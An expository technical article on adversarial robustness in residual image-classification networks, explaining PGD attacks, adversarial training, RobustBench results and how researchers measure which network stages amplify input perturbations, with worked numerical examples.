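# Where residual networks lose robustness: sensitivity to input perturbations from the first convolution to the logits

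## What would it mean for one stage of a network to lose robustness?

A residual network is a deep neural network, used mostly to classify images, that adds the input of each small group of layers to the group's output through a side path. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced the design because plain networks, without side paths, trained worse as they grew deeper. On CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, a 56-layer plain network made more errors than a 20-layer one, even on the training images.

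Residual networks, like other image classifiers, can misclassify a photograph after a change too faint for most people to notice. Anyone who knows the network's weights can compute such a change. Researchers call the altered photograph an adversarial example, and they call a network robust to the extent that its answers stay the same under such changes. The change is made to the pixels, and the wrong answer appears at the last layer, dozens of layers later. There are at least three ways to understand the question of which layer is responsible, and they may identify different layers.

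### One image through a small residual network

The smallest residual network that He and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 has 20 layers with weights. Its input is an image with three colour channels of 32 × 32 pixels each, or 3,072 values in all. The stem, the initial convolution with its normalisation, slides 16 small filters over the image and produces 16 × 32 × 32 activations. A ReLU then sets the negative activations to zero.

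Three stages follow, each with three residual blocks. Write x for what enters a block and R(x) for what the branch, a pair of 3 × 3 convolutions, computes from it. The block outputs

x + R(x),

and in this design another ReLU follows the addition. The skip connection supplies the x. He and colleagues reasoned that if a block's best option is to do nothing, training only has to push R towards zero, which is easier than teaching a stack of nonlinear layers to reproduce its own input.

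Stage 1 keeps the size at 16 × 32 × 32. The first block of stage 2 is a downsampling block. It moves its filters two pixels at a time, which halves the height and width, and it doubles the number of channels, so stage 2 works on 32 × 16 × 16 activations. Stage 3 works on 64 × 8 × 8. In a downsampling block, x and R(x) have different shapes, so the skip connection has to change too. It either takes every second pixel and fills the new channels with zeros, as in these CIFAR-10 networks, or applies a learned linear map W, which makes the block W x + R(x). After stage 3, average pooling replaces each of the 64 grids with its mean, and a linear layer turns those 64 means into ten logits, one score per class. The network predicts the class with the highest logit. Softmax converts the logits into probabilities without changing their order.

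Most of the evidence about where robustness fails comes from larger relatives of this network, and their stages do not line up.

| Network | Stem | Blocks per stage | Branch | Channels leaving each stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 7 × 7, 64 channels, then max pooling | 2, 2, 2, 2 | two 3 × 3 convolutions | 64, 128, 256, 512 |
| ResNet-50 | 7 × 7, 64 channels, then max pooling | 3, 4, 6, 3 | 1 × 1, 3 × 3, 1 × 1 | 256, 512, 1,024, 2,048 |
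| ResNet-110 | 3 × 3, 16 channels | 18, 18, 18 | two 3 × 3 convolutions | 16, 32, 64 |
| WRN-28-10 | 3 × 3, 16 channels | 4, 4, 4 | two 3 × 3 convolutions | 160, 320, 640 |

Kaiming He and colleagues designed ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 for ImageNet photographs, which enter the network at 224 × 224 pixels. With the original stem, a CIFAR-10 image would shrink to a single pixel by the last stage, so people who run ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 usually substitute a 3 × 3 stem and drop the max pooling. "Stage 3" is the last stage of ResNet-110 but the third of four in ResNet-18, so two papers that seem to agree about it may be describing different parts of the network.

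WRN-28-10 is a wide residual network, a type introduced by Zagoruyko and Komodakis in *Wide Residual Networks* (2016). It has 28 layers and ten times the usual number of channels. According to *The Impact of Neural Network Overparameterization on Gradient Confusion* (2019), such networks have three stages, with widths of 16, 32 and 64 times the widening factor, and a depth of four more than six times the number of blocks per stage. *Further advantages of data augmentation on convolutional neural networks* (2019) reports that WRN-28-10 has about 36.5 million parameters, compared with 1.7 million for ResNet-110. Its branches also begin with normalisation and ReLU, and the addition comes last, so nothing clips x along the skip connections of a stage.

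### What an attacker may do, and how training can prepare for it

An attack needs a limit, because an attacker who could change the image freely would always succeed. The usual limit on CIFAR-10 is 8/255 for each colour value. Image files store these values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, and the network receives them on a scale from 0 to 1. The attacker may therefore move each of the image's 3,072 values up or down by as much as eight brightness levels, about 3% of the range, independently of the others. The largest such perturbation has a Euclidean length of √3,072 × 8/255, or about 1.74.

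The standard way to search within that limit is projected gradient descent (PGD). Let L be the loss, a number that is large when the network gives the correct class y a low probability. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write one step of the search as

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) ).

The weights θ stay fixed. The gradient ∇ₓL gives the direction in which changing each pixel value raises the loss. Each value moves by α in that direction, and the projection Π brings any value more than 8/255 from the original back to that limit. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They took this as evidence that a network that withstands PGD will also withstand other gradient-based attacks.

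Natural training picks the weights that minimise the average loss on clean images. Adversarial training minimises the average of the worst loss that an allowed perturbation δ can cause:

minimise over θ: average over (x, y) of max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y).

Each training iteration first runs PGD on a batch of images, then updates the weights using the perturbed images. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, use ten PGD steps of 2/255 and estimate that such an iteration takes nine times as much compute as an ordinary one.

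Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is, strictly, the share that it classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation. Nobody can compute this exactly for a large network. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) point out in *RobustBench* that an attack gives only an upper bound, because a stronger one might succeed where it failed. Their benchmark therefore uses AutoAttack, a sequence of four attacks, each run only on the images that the network still classifies correctly after the earlier ones. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their step size automatically, the third looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the network's classification, and the fourth uses no gradients.

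The problem is still far from solved. As of 2 April 2026, the public leaderboard RobustBench lists a naturally trained WRN-28-10 at 94.78% clean accuracy and 0.0% robust accuracy under the 8/255 limit. The top entry, a 94-layer wide residual network that Bartoldson and colleagues trained with 300 million synthetic images, has 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy. An attacker can still make it misclassify about a fifth of the test images, in addition to the 6% it gets wrong without an attack. Robust accuracy has improved from the 44.04% of Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network, but the leading entry dates from 2024. The top ten entries are all wide residual networks or combinations that contain one.

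The second-place entry, MeanSparse, illustrates why measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound. It adds an operation to the leading network after training, and its accuracy under AutoAttack is 75.28%. Accuracy falls to 73.10% under a version of PGD that replaces the added operation with a smooth approximation when computing gradients. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) still ranks MeanSparse first, based on the higher figure.

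A perfect score is probably out of reach under this limit. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted scaling laws to many training runs and predict that scores will plateau near 90%. From a small test with people, they estimate that human accuracy would also level off at about 90%, because roughly one attacked image in ten no longer fits its original label. If 90% is the ceiling, the remaining gap is about 16 points instead of 26. They estimate that closing it by scale alone would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, while their best network used a little over 10²¹.

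### How much a layer can stretch a small change

The logits tell us that an attack succeeded. Following it through the network requires a way to describe what each layer does to a small difference. Rothauge, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Residual Networks as Nonlinear Systems*, use the standard tool, the Jacobian. If a piece of the network turns y into z, its Jacobian J is the matrix of derivatives of z with respect to y, and a small change δy at the input causes a change of approximately

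δz ≈ J δy

at the output. For a residual block with a final ReLU,

J = D (I + J_R),

where J_R is the Jacobian of the branch, I is the identity matrix that the skip connection contributes, and D is a diagonal matrix of ones and zeros that marks which activations the ReLU lets through. The Jacobian of a stage is the product of those of its blocks.

How much a matrix stretches a perturbation depends on the perturbation's direction. The singular values are the stretching factors along a set of perpendicular directions, and a perturbation with components a₁, a₂, … along these directions comes out with length √(a₁²σ₁² + a₂²σ₂² + …). Suppose a piece of the network takes 4,096 activations, with one singular value of 20 and all the others equal to 1. A perturbation along the direction with singular value 20 grows twentyfold. Random noise spreads over all 4,096 directions and typically grows by about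 5%. This is why a network can withstand random noise and still fail under an attack of the same size.

The Jacobian describes only very small changes. A perturbation of 8/255 can switch ReLUs on or off along the way, and then the matrix computed at the clean image no longer applies. The local Lipschitz constant avoids the approximation. For a function f and an image x it is the largest value of

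‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ / ‖δ‖

over all δ up to a chosen length. As that length shrinks to zero, the constant approaches the largest singular value of the Jacobian, at least where the function is smooth.

If the local Lipschitz constant is K, a perturbation of length ‖δ‖ moves the logits by at most K · ‖δ‖, so the gap between any two of them changes by at most √2 · K · ‖δ‖. The perturbation therefore cannot change the answer if this bound is smaller than the margin, the gap between the correct logit and the largest other logit. For a margin of 10 and the longest perturbation that 8/255 allows, this guarantee requires K to be below about 4.1.

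Multiplying the constants of successive stages gives an upper limit on the constant for the whole network. This limit is often far too high, because the perturbation leaving one stage may not point in the direction that the next stage stretches most. A large constant at one stage therefore does not prove that attacks exploit it.

### Three meanings of "where"

Losing robustness at a stage could mean that the stage amplifies the perturbation. To measure this, we can run the clean and attacked images through the network, subtract their activations at each layer, and take the L2 norm of the difference. If the norm is eight times as large at a stage's output as at its input, that stage has amplified the perturbation. A later stage can reduce the difference again.

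A stage may also destroy information about the class. Suppose an attacked photograph of a cat and a clean photograph of a dog produce identical activations at the end of stage 2. The later layers receive only those activations, so they give both images the same logits and cannot classify both correctly, whatever their weights. Later layers can reverse growth but not this loss, which depends only on the layers up to that point. Tensor sizes do not force such a loss in the early stages, since even stage 3 of the small network above has 4,096 activations for an image of 3,072 values. Pooling to 64 numbers must discard some information, though that information may be irrelevant to the class.

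Losing robustness at a stage could also mean that the stage's weights must change before the network becomes robust. Researchers study this by retraining some layers while freezing the rest. There may be no single stage that must change, because retraining any one of several might be enough.

A two-layer network is enough to show how these meanings differ. Its input is two numbers, x₁ and x₂. The class is "plus" if x₁ = 1 and "minus" if x₁ = −1, and x₂ is 0 on every clean input. The network outputs "plus" when its final score s is positive. The attacker may shift each input number by up to 0.1.

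In network A, layer 1 copies both numbers and layer 2 computes s = x₁ + 20x₂. The network classifies every clean input correctly, and the weight of 20 doesn't affect the natural training loss because x₂ is always 0 on clean inputs. Suppose the attacker takes a plus input and sets x₂ to −0.1. After layer 1, the perturbation still has length 0.1, compared with 1 for the clean activation. Layer 2 multiplies the perturbation by 20, so it contributes −2 and the score drops from 1 to −1.

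All the growth happens in layer 2, yet either layer can be the site of the repair. One can set the weight of 20 to zero. One can equally leave layer 2 alone and make layer 1 output 0 in place of x₂. Both changes give s = x₁, which stays at 0.9 or above on plus inputs whatever the attacker does. (In photographs a direction like x₂ may well carry some evidence about the class, and then removing it costs clean accuracy.)

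Network B computes the same score differently. Its layer 1 outputs a single number, h = 0.05x₁ + x₂, and its layer 2 multiplies h by 20. The attack has the same length as in network A at every point, but the attacked plus input now gives h = 0.05 − 0.1 = −0.05, exactly what a clean minus input gives. Layer 1 has erased the class information without lengthening the perturbation, and no change to layer 2 can recover that information.

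| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the perturbation at the input, after layer 1, after layer 2 | 0.1, 0.1, 2 | 0.1, 0.1, 2 |
| Where the perturbation grows | layer 2 | layer 2 |
| Where the class becomes unrecoverable | layer 2 | layer 1 |
| Which layer can be repaired alone | either | layer 1 only |

The two networks agree on every input, so no test of accuracy, clean or robust, can tell them apart. Stage gain, the ratio of a perturbation's size on leaving a stage to its size on entering, can't either. The perturbation-to-signal ratio can, because it divides the perturbation's size by the size of the clean activation at the same layer. After layer 1 it is 0.1 in network A and 2 in network B, whose first layer has shrunk the useful signal to 0.05. Raw perturbation sizes also depend on how the weights are scaled. Multiplying the weights in layer 1 of network A by 20 and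 dividing those in layer 2 by 20 leaves the score unchanged but moves all the growth to layer 1.

Skip connections complicate the repair. If layer 1 of network A were a residual block without a final ReLU, setting its branch to zero would not remove x₂, because the skip connection would carry it through unchanged. The branch would have to output −x₂ to cancel it. A block that leaves a harmful direction unchanged therefore has a gain of exactly one in that direction, so measuring growth won't identify it even when it is a good place for the repair.

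## How is the sensitivity of each stage measured?

To find where a perturbation grows, researchers compare a network's activations on a clean image with those on its perturbed copy, in five steps.

1. Choose the points of measurement. In a three-stage network they might be the input, the output of the stem, the output of each stage, and the logits.
2. Make the perturbed copy, using random noise or an attack such as PGD.
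3. Run both images through the network and record the activations at every chosen point. Batch normalisation, the operation that recentres and rescales each channel after a convolution, has to use its stored averages here. Otherwise it would compute new ones from the perturbed images, and the comparison would mix two effects.
4. Subtract the clean activations from the perturbed ones and compute the size of the difference.
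5. Repeat this for many images and average.

Let aₖ be the clean activations at point k, flattened into a vector, and let δₖ be the perturbation at that point. Point 0 is the input.

| Measure | Formula | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulative gain | ‖δₖ‖ / ‖δ₀‖ | growth since the input |
| Stage gain | ‖δₖ‖ / ‖δₖ₋₁‖ | growth within one stage |
| Perturbation-to-signal ratio | ‖δₖ‖ / ‖aₖ‖ | size relative to the clean activations |
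| Cosine similarity | ⟨aₖ, aₖ + δₖ⟩ / (‖aₖ‖ · ‖aₖ + δₖ‖) | change of direction (1 means none) |

The perturbation-to-signal ratio goes by several names. The one used here comes from Bakiskan, Cekic and Madhow (2022), *Early Layers Are More Important For Adversarial Robustness*. They compute the ratio for each image after every convolution and convert the averages to decibels. In the usual convention, 0 dB means the perturbation is as large as the signal, and −20 dB means it is a tenth as large. *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017) had already used the same fraction as a "perturbation level". Khalooei, Homayounpour and Amirmazlaghani (2022), in *Layer-wise Regularized Adversarial Training using Layers Sustainability Analysis framework*, call it relative error. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026), which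 doesn't deal with images, uses it as a vulnerability score for each layer.

### One set of measurements, two verdicts

The following numbers are invented. They describe one attacked image in a three-stage residual network.

| Point | Clean norm | Perturbation norm | Cumulative gain | Stage gain | Ratio | Growth of the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 30 | 1 | 1 | | 0.033 | |
| Stem | 60 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.05 | 1.5 |
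| Stage 1 | 120 | 9 | 9 | 3 | 0.075 | 1.5 |
| Stage 2 | 40 | 8 | 8 | 0.89 | 0.2 | 2.67 |
| Stage 3 | 10 | 6 | 6 | 0.75 | 0.6 | 3 |
| Logits | 12 | 12 | 12 | 2 | 1 | 1.67 |

The stem and stage 1 are the most sensitive by stage gain, because each triples the perturbation, while stages 2 and 3 shrink it slightly. But stages 2 and 3 are the most sensitive by the growth of the ratio.

The ranking reverses because the clean activations (the signal) also change size. Each stage multiplies the ratio of perturbation to signal by the perturbation's gain divided by the signal's gain. The stem and stage 1 triple the perturbation but also double the signal, so the ratio rises by a factor of only 3/2. Stage 2 reduces the perturbation by a ninth and the signal by two thirds, so the ratio rises by a factor of (8/9)/(1/3), or about 2.67.

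The ratio is the better guide to whether signal and perturbation will be hard to separate in later layers, but its denominator, the clean norm, includes everything the layer computes from the image, even what is irrelevant to the class. If stage 3 discards the texture of the background, the clean norm falls and the ratio rises, although no evidence about the class has been lost.

A layer's high ratio may also originate in earlier layers. Khalooei and colleagues average the relative error over images and layers, and flag a layer as vulnerable if its value exceeds that average by more than η standard deviations, where η is tuned. In the invented network, this rule would flag only the logits at η = 1 and would add stage 3 at η = 0.5. However, most of the perturbation in the logits comes from earlier layers, since the ratio is already 0.6 at the input to the last layer.

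Cosine similarity measures how much a perturbation changes the direction of the activation vector. When the perturbation is 0.6 times as long as the clean vector, the cosine can lie anywhere between 0.8 and 1. If it is 1, the perturbation has only lengthened or shortened the vector. If stage 3's output becomes 60% longer in this way, pooling and the linear layer multiply every logit by 1.6, apart from its constant bias, and the order of the logits barely changes. A perturbation of the same length at right angles to the clean vector could change the relative sizes of the features and therefore the predicted class.

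Even at the logits, the size of a perturbation doesn't reliably indicate its effect on the prediction. Adding about 3.8 to all ten logits produces a perturbation of length 12, as in the table, but leaves the predicted class and every probability unchanged. *Depth Laws for the Precision Floor of Trained Neural Networks* (2026), a study of numerical precision, defines amplification as the relative perturbation of the logits divided by that of the input, which gives 30 for the invented network, compared with a cumulative gain of 12. The paper then uses a "predictive" version that measures only the directions relevant to the prediction. For classification, the simplest check of this kind is to report the change in the margin alongside the norm.

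### Random noise or an attack

Random noise and an attack can be compared fairly only if they start at the same size. Rothauge and colleagues attacked images with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step in the direction of the gradient's signs, and scaled uniform random noise to the same magnitude. Without this scaling, noise with the same per-pixel limit as the attack would usually be smaller. On a CIFAR-10 image, noise drawn uniformly between −8/255 and 8/255 has a Euclidean length of about 1.0, while the largest attack within the same limit has a length of 1.74.

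The measured sensitivity also depends on the strength of the attack. In Khalooei and colleagues' experiments on four architectures, including a wide residual network, PGD produced much higher relative errors than FGSM. A curve made with a weak attack may therefore understate the growth that a stronger attack would cause.

The direction of a perturbation can matter more than its size. *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* tested this by putting denoising networks in front of Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier that isn't a residual network. One denoiser, trained to restore the original pixels, removed much of the perturbation from the image, but what remained grew from layer to layer and ended up almost as large as in the attacked image. Another, trained to restore the original logits, left the image's pixels further from the clean image than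 the attack had, but at the final layer the perturbation was close to that caused by random noise. The curves average only 30 images, but the difference is large enough to show that a perturbation's initial size doesn't predict its size at the final layer.

### Attacking the logits or attacking a layer

PGD normally searches for a perturbation that increases the loss, which is computed from the logits, and the researcher records how it changes each layer's activations. Researchers can also search for the allowed perturbation that most changes a particular layer's activations.

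The two searches can give very different results. Suppose that stage 1 stretches one direction tenfold and another twofold, and that the later layers completely remove the first. Changes along the first direction then can't affect the logits, so a successful attack on the logits uses the second, and the gain measured at stage 1 is 2. A search aimed at stage 1 finds a gain of 10, which is the most that any allowed perturbation could produce at that stage, whether or not it affects the logits.

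Croce and colleagues aimed at each layer separately when they compared WRN-28-10 networks. For each of 256 images, they searched within the 8/255 limit for two perturbed versions x₁ and x₂ that maximise

‖f(x₁) − f(x₂)‖₁ / ‖x₁ − x₂‖∞,

where f is the network up to the layer of interest. The L1 norm in the numerator adds up the absolute changes, and the L∞ norm in the denominator takes the largest change to any pixel value. The search took 50 steps. Because it starts afresh for every layer, the resulting curve doesn't follow one perturbation through the network. The images that disturb stage 1 most may differ from those that disturb stage 2 most, so dividing the value at stage 2 by the value at stage 1 doesn't give a stage gain.

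Other attacks push a layer's activations toward a chosen target, such as the activations of a photograph from another class. *LOTS about Attacking Deep Features* (2016) does this by changing the pixels to reduce the squared distance, or a similar Euclidean loss, between the layer's activations and the target. According to the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), Sabour and colleagues used this approach and then reconstructed images from the resulting activations. The reconstructions resembled the target photograph, although the attacked image still looked like the original. Such an attack tests for lost class information as well as for growth in the perturbation.

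Another method perturbs a layer's activations directly instead of the image. In *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models*, Kumari, Singh and colleagues (2019) first attacked the test images and recorded, for each one, the largest change to any activation at a given layer. They averaged these changes and set a limit proportional to the average. They then ran PGD on the layer's activations within that limit and counted how many images the remaining layers still classified correctly. In adversarially trained networks, accuracy was lower under this attack than under an attack on the image.

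That result is weaker evidence of a fault in the later layers than it seems. The limit allows every activation to change by an amount set by the largest change. If the largest change at a layer is 0.5 and the typical change is 0.05, an attacker who changes every activation by 0.5 creates a perturbation ten times as long as the real one, and perhaps no permitted image could cause it.

Kumari and colleagues searched for pixel changes that would reproduce the harmful hidden-layer activations. On CIFAR-10, these changes reduced the accuracy of an adversarially trained network to 47.46%, while ten steps of ordinary PGD reduced it to 47.41%. In this test, aiming at a hidden layer gave no advantage when the attack had to go through the image.

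Their estimate of the local Lipschitz constant, by contrast, can be too low, because they saved computation by sampling random noise around the activations instead of searching for the worst direction. For the earlier matrix that stretches a single direction twentyfold, random noise would typically give an estimate near 1.05, although the true constant is 20.

### The norm and the number of activations

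The three stages of the small CIFAR-10 network have 16,384, 8,192 and 4,096 activations. Suppose a perturbation changes every activation by 0.01 at the end of both stage 1 and stage 2. Its L2 norm falls from 1.28 to 0.91, a stage gain of 0.71. Its L1 norm halves, while its L∞ norm stays the same. The L1 and L2 norms decrease only because stage 2 has fewer activations, not because each activation changes less.

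Dividing the L2 norm by the square root of the number of activations would give a gain of exactly 1 here. Rothauge and colleagues also normalise by the size of the activation maps, since this changes between stages. But no normalisation is neutral for every perturbation. If only one activation changes and that change passes through stage 2 unaltered, the square-root correction would show growth of 41%.

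Bakiskan and colleagues use the ratio partly because it removes this dimension effect, since the number of activations affects both numerator and denominator. The choice of norm still matters when the signal and the perturbation are spread differently across the activations, as can happen after a ReLU, where many activations are zero. If 100 of 10,000 activations equal 1, the rest are zero, and a perturbation changes all 10,000 by 0.02, the ratio is 0.02 in the L∞ norm, 0.2 in the L2 norm and 2 in the L1 norm.

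Average pooling is an extreme case. In the small CIFAR-10 network, where each grid has 64 activations, it shrinks the L2 norm of any perturbation at least eightfold. A change that is equal across the grid shrinks by a factor of exactly eight, and one whose positive and negative parts cancel disappears. Measurements of "the output of the last stage" will therefore differ by a factor of eight or more depending on whether they are taken before or after pooling.

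### Before or after the addition

Sensitivity can be measured at several points in a residual block, and the results can differ. Suppose the skip connection carries a clean vector of length 10 with a perturbation of length 1, and the branch outputs a clean vector of length 1 with a perturbation of length 0.8. At the end of the branch, the ratio of perturbation length to clean length is 0.8. After the addition, the perturbation has a length between 0.2 and 1.8, depending on whether the two perturbations oppose or reinforce each other. If the clean vectors are at right angles, their sum has a length of about 10, so the ratio is between 0.02 and 0.18.

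Measurements taken after each convolution, as in Bakiskan and colleagues' curves, mostly describe the residual branches, but the next block receives the sum of the branch and the skip connection. To describe a whole stage, it is safer to measure the output of its last addition.

Normalisation can change the ratio just as much. For example, if a channel's clean activations lie between 9 and 11 and each is perturbed by 0.5, the ratio is about 0.05. Batch normalisation subtracts the channel's average, say 10, which leaves clean values between −1 and 1 but doesn't change the perturbation, so the ratio rises to at least 0.5. It then divides the activations and the perturbation by the same number, which doesn't affect the ratio. A ReLU changes the ratio again because it removes any perturbation of activations that are negative for both the clean and perturbed images.

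### The same network with different gains

The rescaling that moved all the growth in the two-layer network A to its first layer also works when a ReLU separates the layers. Let a layer compute a = ReLU(Wx + b), and let the next layer apply the weights V to a. Replace W and b with cW and cb, for some positive c, and replace V with V/c. For positive c, ReLU(cz) = c · ReLU(z), so the first layer now outputs ca. The next layer computes

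(V/c)(ca) = Va,

exactly as before. The network gives the same logits for every image, clean or attacked. At the rescaled layer, the perturbation is now cδ. The gain into that layer is c times as large, and the gain out of it is c times smaller. The perturbation-to-signal ratio stays the same, because ‖cδ‖ / ‖ca‖ = ‖δ‖ / ‖a‖. Cosine similarity doesn't change either.

In the invented network, setting c to 1/9 at the end of stage 1 reduces the perturbation there from 9 to 1 and the clean norm from 120 to 13.3, so their ratio stays at 0.075. The gain of stage 1 falls from 3 to 0.33, and that of stage 2 rises from 0.89 to 8. Someone looking only at the gains would attribute almost all of the amplification to stage 2, although the network still computes the same function.

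Skip connections restrict this freedom. Each block adds its branch's output to its input, so both must be rescaled by the same factor, and c has to apply to the whole stage. In networks with learned linear maps on the skip connections between stages, dividing that map and the branch's first convolution by c in the next downsampling block undoes the rescaling. The original CIFAR-10 networks have no weights on those connections, so the factor persists through the last stage and only the final linear layer can remove it. Their stage gains are therefore less arbitrary than those of ResNet-18 or ResNet-50.

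The argument also applies to bounds computed from the weights. *Large Norms of CNN Layers Do Not Hurt Adversarial Robustness* (2020) shows that large norms in individual layers need not give the network a large Lipschitz constant, and that a robust classifier's constant can be arbitrarily large. For example, multiplying all the logits by 100 multiplies the constant by 100, but the margins grow by the same factor and no prediction changes.

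Rescaling does not change the ratio, but other changes that preserve the network's function can. For example, one can add a constant to each output of a fully connected layer and adjust the next layer's biases to cancel it. This changes the clean norm, and therefore the ratio, without changing the function or the perturbation.

Activation functions can similarly affect comparisons between real networks. In Croce and colleagues' comparison, two of the most robust networks seemed less smooth in the middle layers than all the others except the naturally trained one. Croce and colleagues suggest this is because both used Swish, a smooth alternative to ReLU. When they scaled each output vector to length 1, so that only its direction counted, all the robust networks had values of the same order of magnitude at every layer.

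In *Suppress and Diversify*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) compute the cumulative gain of each channel in ResNet-18 under natural corruptions such as Gaussian noise and fog. They call a channel's feature robust if its gain is below a threshold, and find fewer robust features in deeper layers. But their formula divides by the change to the image, not by the clean feature, so a layer with larger activations would have fewer robust features at the same threshold. Comparisons within one layer are somewhat safer. When they kept only the lower-gain half of the stem's channels and retrained a linear classifier on clean images, corruption reduced accuracy less than when they kept the other half. The measure therefore seems useful for comparing channels in the stem, even if its trend with depth is hard to interpret.

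### What a comparable measurement has to state

Published measurements differ in almost all of these choices.

| Study | Network | Change to the image | Measure | Norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* | Inception v3 | iterative attack, Gaussian noise | ratio | L1 |
| Rothauge and colleagues | ResNet-110 | FGSM, uniform noise of equal size | perturbation size, adjusted for number of activations | L2 |
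| Croce and colleagues | WRN-28-10 | separate search for each layer | cumulative gain | L1 over L∞ |
| Bakiskan and colleagues | residual network with four stages of two blocks | 100-step PGD on the loss | ratio | L2 |
| Khalooei and colleagues | wide residual network | PGD, FGSM, several kinds of noise | ratio | L2 |
| Yang and colleagues | ResNet-18 | natural corruptions | cumulative gain per channel | normalised L2 |

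A report has to include the network, its training and the points of measurement, including their position relative to normalisation, ReLU, addition and pooling. It also has to include the limit on perturbation size, the number of attack steps and the attack's target. The scale of the input matters because many programs divide pixel values by their standard deviation, about 0.25 on CIFAR-10, before the stem. Measuring the input after that division makes its perturbation four times as large and the stem's gain a quarter as large.

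The measured sensitivity also depends on how the results are averaged over images. If the perturbation has length 1 for two images whose clean norms are 1 and 19, the average of the two ratios of perturbation to clean norm is 0.53, but the average perturbation divided by the average clean norm is 0.1. The choice of images also affects the result. Rothauge and colleagues used only attacks that succeeded on images the network had classified correctly, which favours large perturbations at the logits. Bakiskan and colleagues ran each experiment once and give no error bars, so small differences between neighbouring layers in their curves are weak evidence of a real difference in sensitivity.

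Comparisons between different networks need the most caution. In *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018) could easily see the noise that attacks caused in a ResNet-50's activations, but found it hard to compare noise levels across architectures or training methods, because training a network with even one added denoising block tended to change the size and distribution of all its features. It is therefore most useful to publish both raw norms, ‖aₖ‖ and ‖δₖ‖, for every image and point of measurement. Readers can then compute both gains and the ratio, and check whether the same stage seems most sensitive under each measure.

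## Can the weights alone show which layers amplify?

Measuring stage gains requires images and an attack, but the weights alone are enough to compute an upper limit on how much a layer can stretch any perturbation, whatever the image. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) proposed computing this limit for every layer. In real networks, the limits are a poor match for what attacks do, so they don't reliably show which layers amplify.

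### The spectral norm of a convolution

Apart from its bias, a convolution is linear, so one could write it as a matrix. In stage 1 of the 20-layer CIFAR-10 network, this matrix would have 16,384 rows and 16,384 columns but only 2,304 distinct weights, repeated at every position. Its largest singular value, called the spectral norm, is the largest factor by which the convolution can lengthen a perturbation in the L2 norm.

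Szegedy and colleagues avoided building the huge matrix by using the Fourier transform. If the input is a regular wave pattern, a convolution that moves one pixel at a time outputs the same pattern and changes only its strength and phase in each channel. This holds exactly if the image wraps around at its edges. For each spatial frequency, a small matrix with one row per output channel and one column per input channel describes the change. The spectral norm is the largest singular value in any of these matrices. The stage 1 convolution has 1,024 of them, each 16 × 16.

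Two single-channel filters show what this number leaves out. The first has nine weights of 1/9, so it averages each 3 × 3 patch. It leaves a uniform shift in brightness unchanged but reduces a checkerboard of +1 and −1 to a ninth of its size, because five of the nine values have one sign and four have the other. The second filter has the same weights, except that the four next to the centre (above, below, left and right) are negative. It leaves the checkerboard unchanged and reduces the uniform shift to a ninth. Both filters have a spectral norm of 1, but applied one after the other they shrink every perturbation at least ninefold, because each filter strongly reduces the patterns that the other preserves.

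### Multiplying the layers

If layer k can stretch a perturbation by at most Lₖ, then a network f with K layers satisfies

‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ ≤ L₁ · L₂ · … · L_K · ‖δ‖.

ReLU doesn't increase the product, since setting negative values to zero never moves two activations further apart. Szegedy and colleagues computed the factors for AlexNet, an eight-layer ImageNet network without skip connections.

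| Layer | Size | Stride | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 11 × 11, 3 to 96 channels | 4 | 2.75 |
| Convolution 2 | 5 × 5, 96 to 256 channels | 1 | 10 |
| Convolution 3 | 3 × 3, 256 to 384 channels | 1 | 7 |
| Convolution 4 | 3 × 3, 384 to 384 channels | 1 | 7.5 |
| Convolution 5 | 3 × 3, 384 to 256 channels | 1 | 11 |
| Fully connected 1 | 9,216 to 4,096 | | 3.12 |
| Fully connected 2 | 4,096 to 4,096 | | 4 |
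| Fully connected 3 | 4,096 to 1,000 | | 4 |

"Intriguing properties of neural networks" concludes that instability can appear as early as the first convolution. Its table supports this only in that the first convolution's bound, 2.75, is greater than 1. That bound is the lowest of all eight layers.

The eight bounds multiply to about 793,000. With a margin of 10, their product guarantees an unchanged answer only for perturbations shorter than about 0.000009. Changing one colour value of one pixel by a single brightness level produces a perturbation more than 400 times that length. Szegedy and colleagues warned that although small bounds rule out adversarial examples, large bounds don't imply that they exist.

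The ranking of the layers is also partly arbitrary, because rescaling affects these bounds just as it affects stage gains. Doubling the output of convolution 4 and halving the weights of convolution 5 would change their bounds from 7.5 and 11 to 15 and 5.5, giving convolution 4 the largest bound in the network.

### What a skip connection adds to the bound

Suppose the branch R of a residual block has a Lipschitz constant of L, so that it stretches differences by at most L. For two inputs x and y,

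‖(x + R(x)) − (y + R(y))‖ ≤ ‖x − y‖ + ‖R(x) − R(y)‖ ≤ (1 + L) · ‖x − y‖.

The block's constant is therefore at most 1 + L. In a downsampling block with a learned map W on the skip connection, the spectral norm of W replaces the 1.

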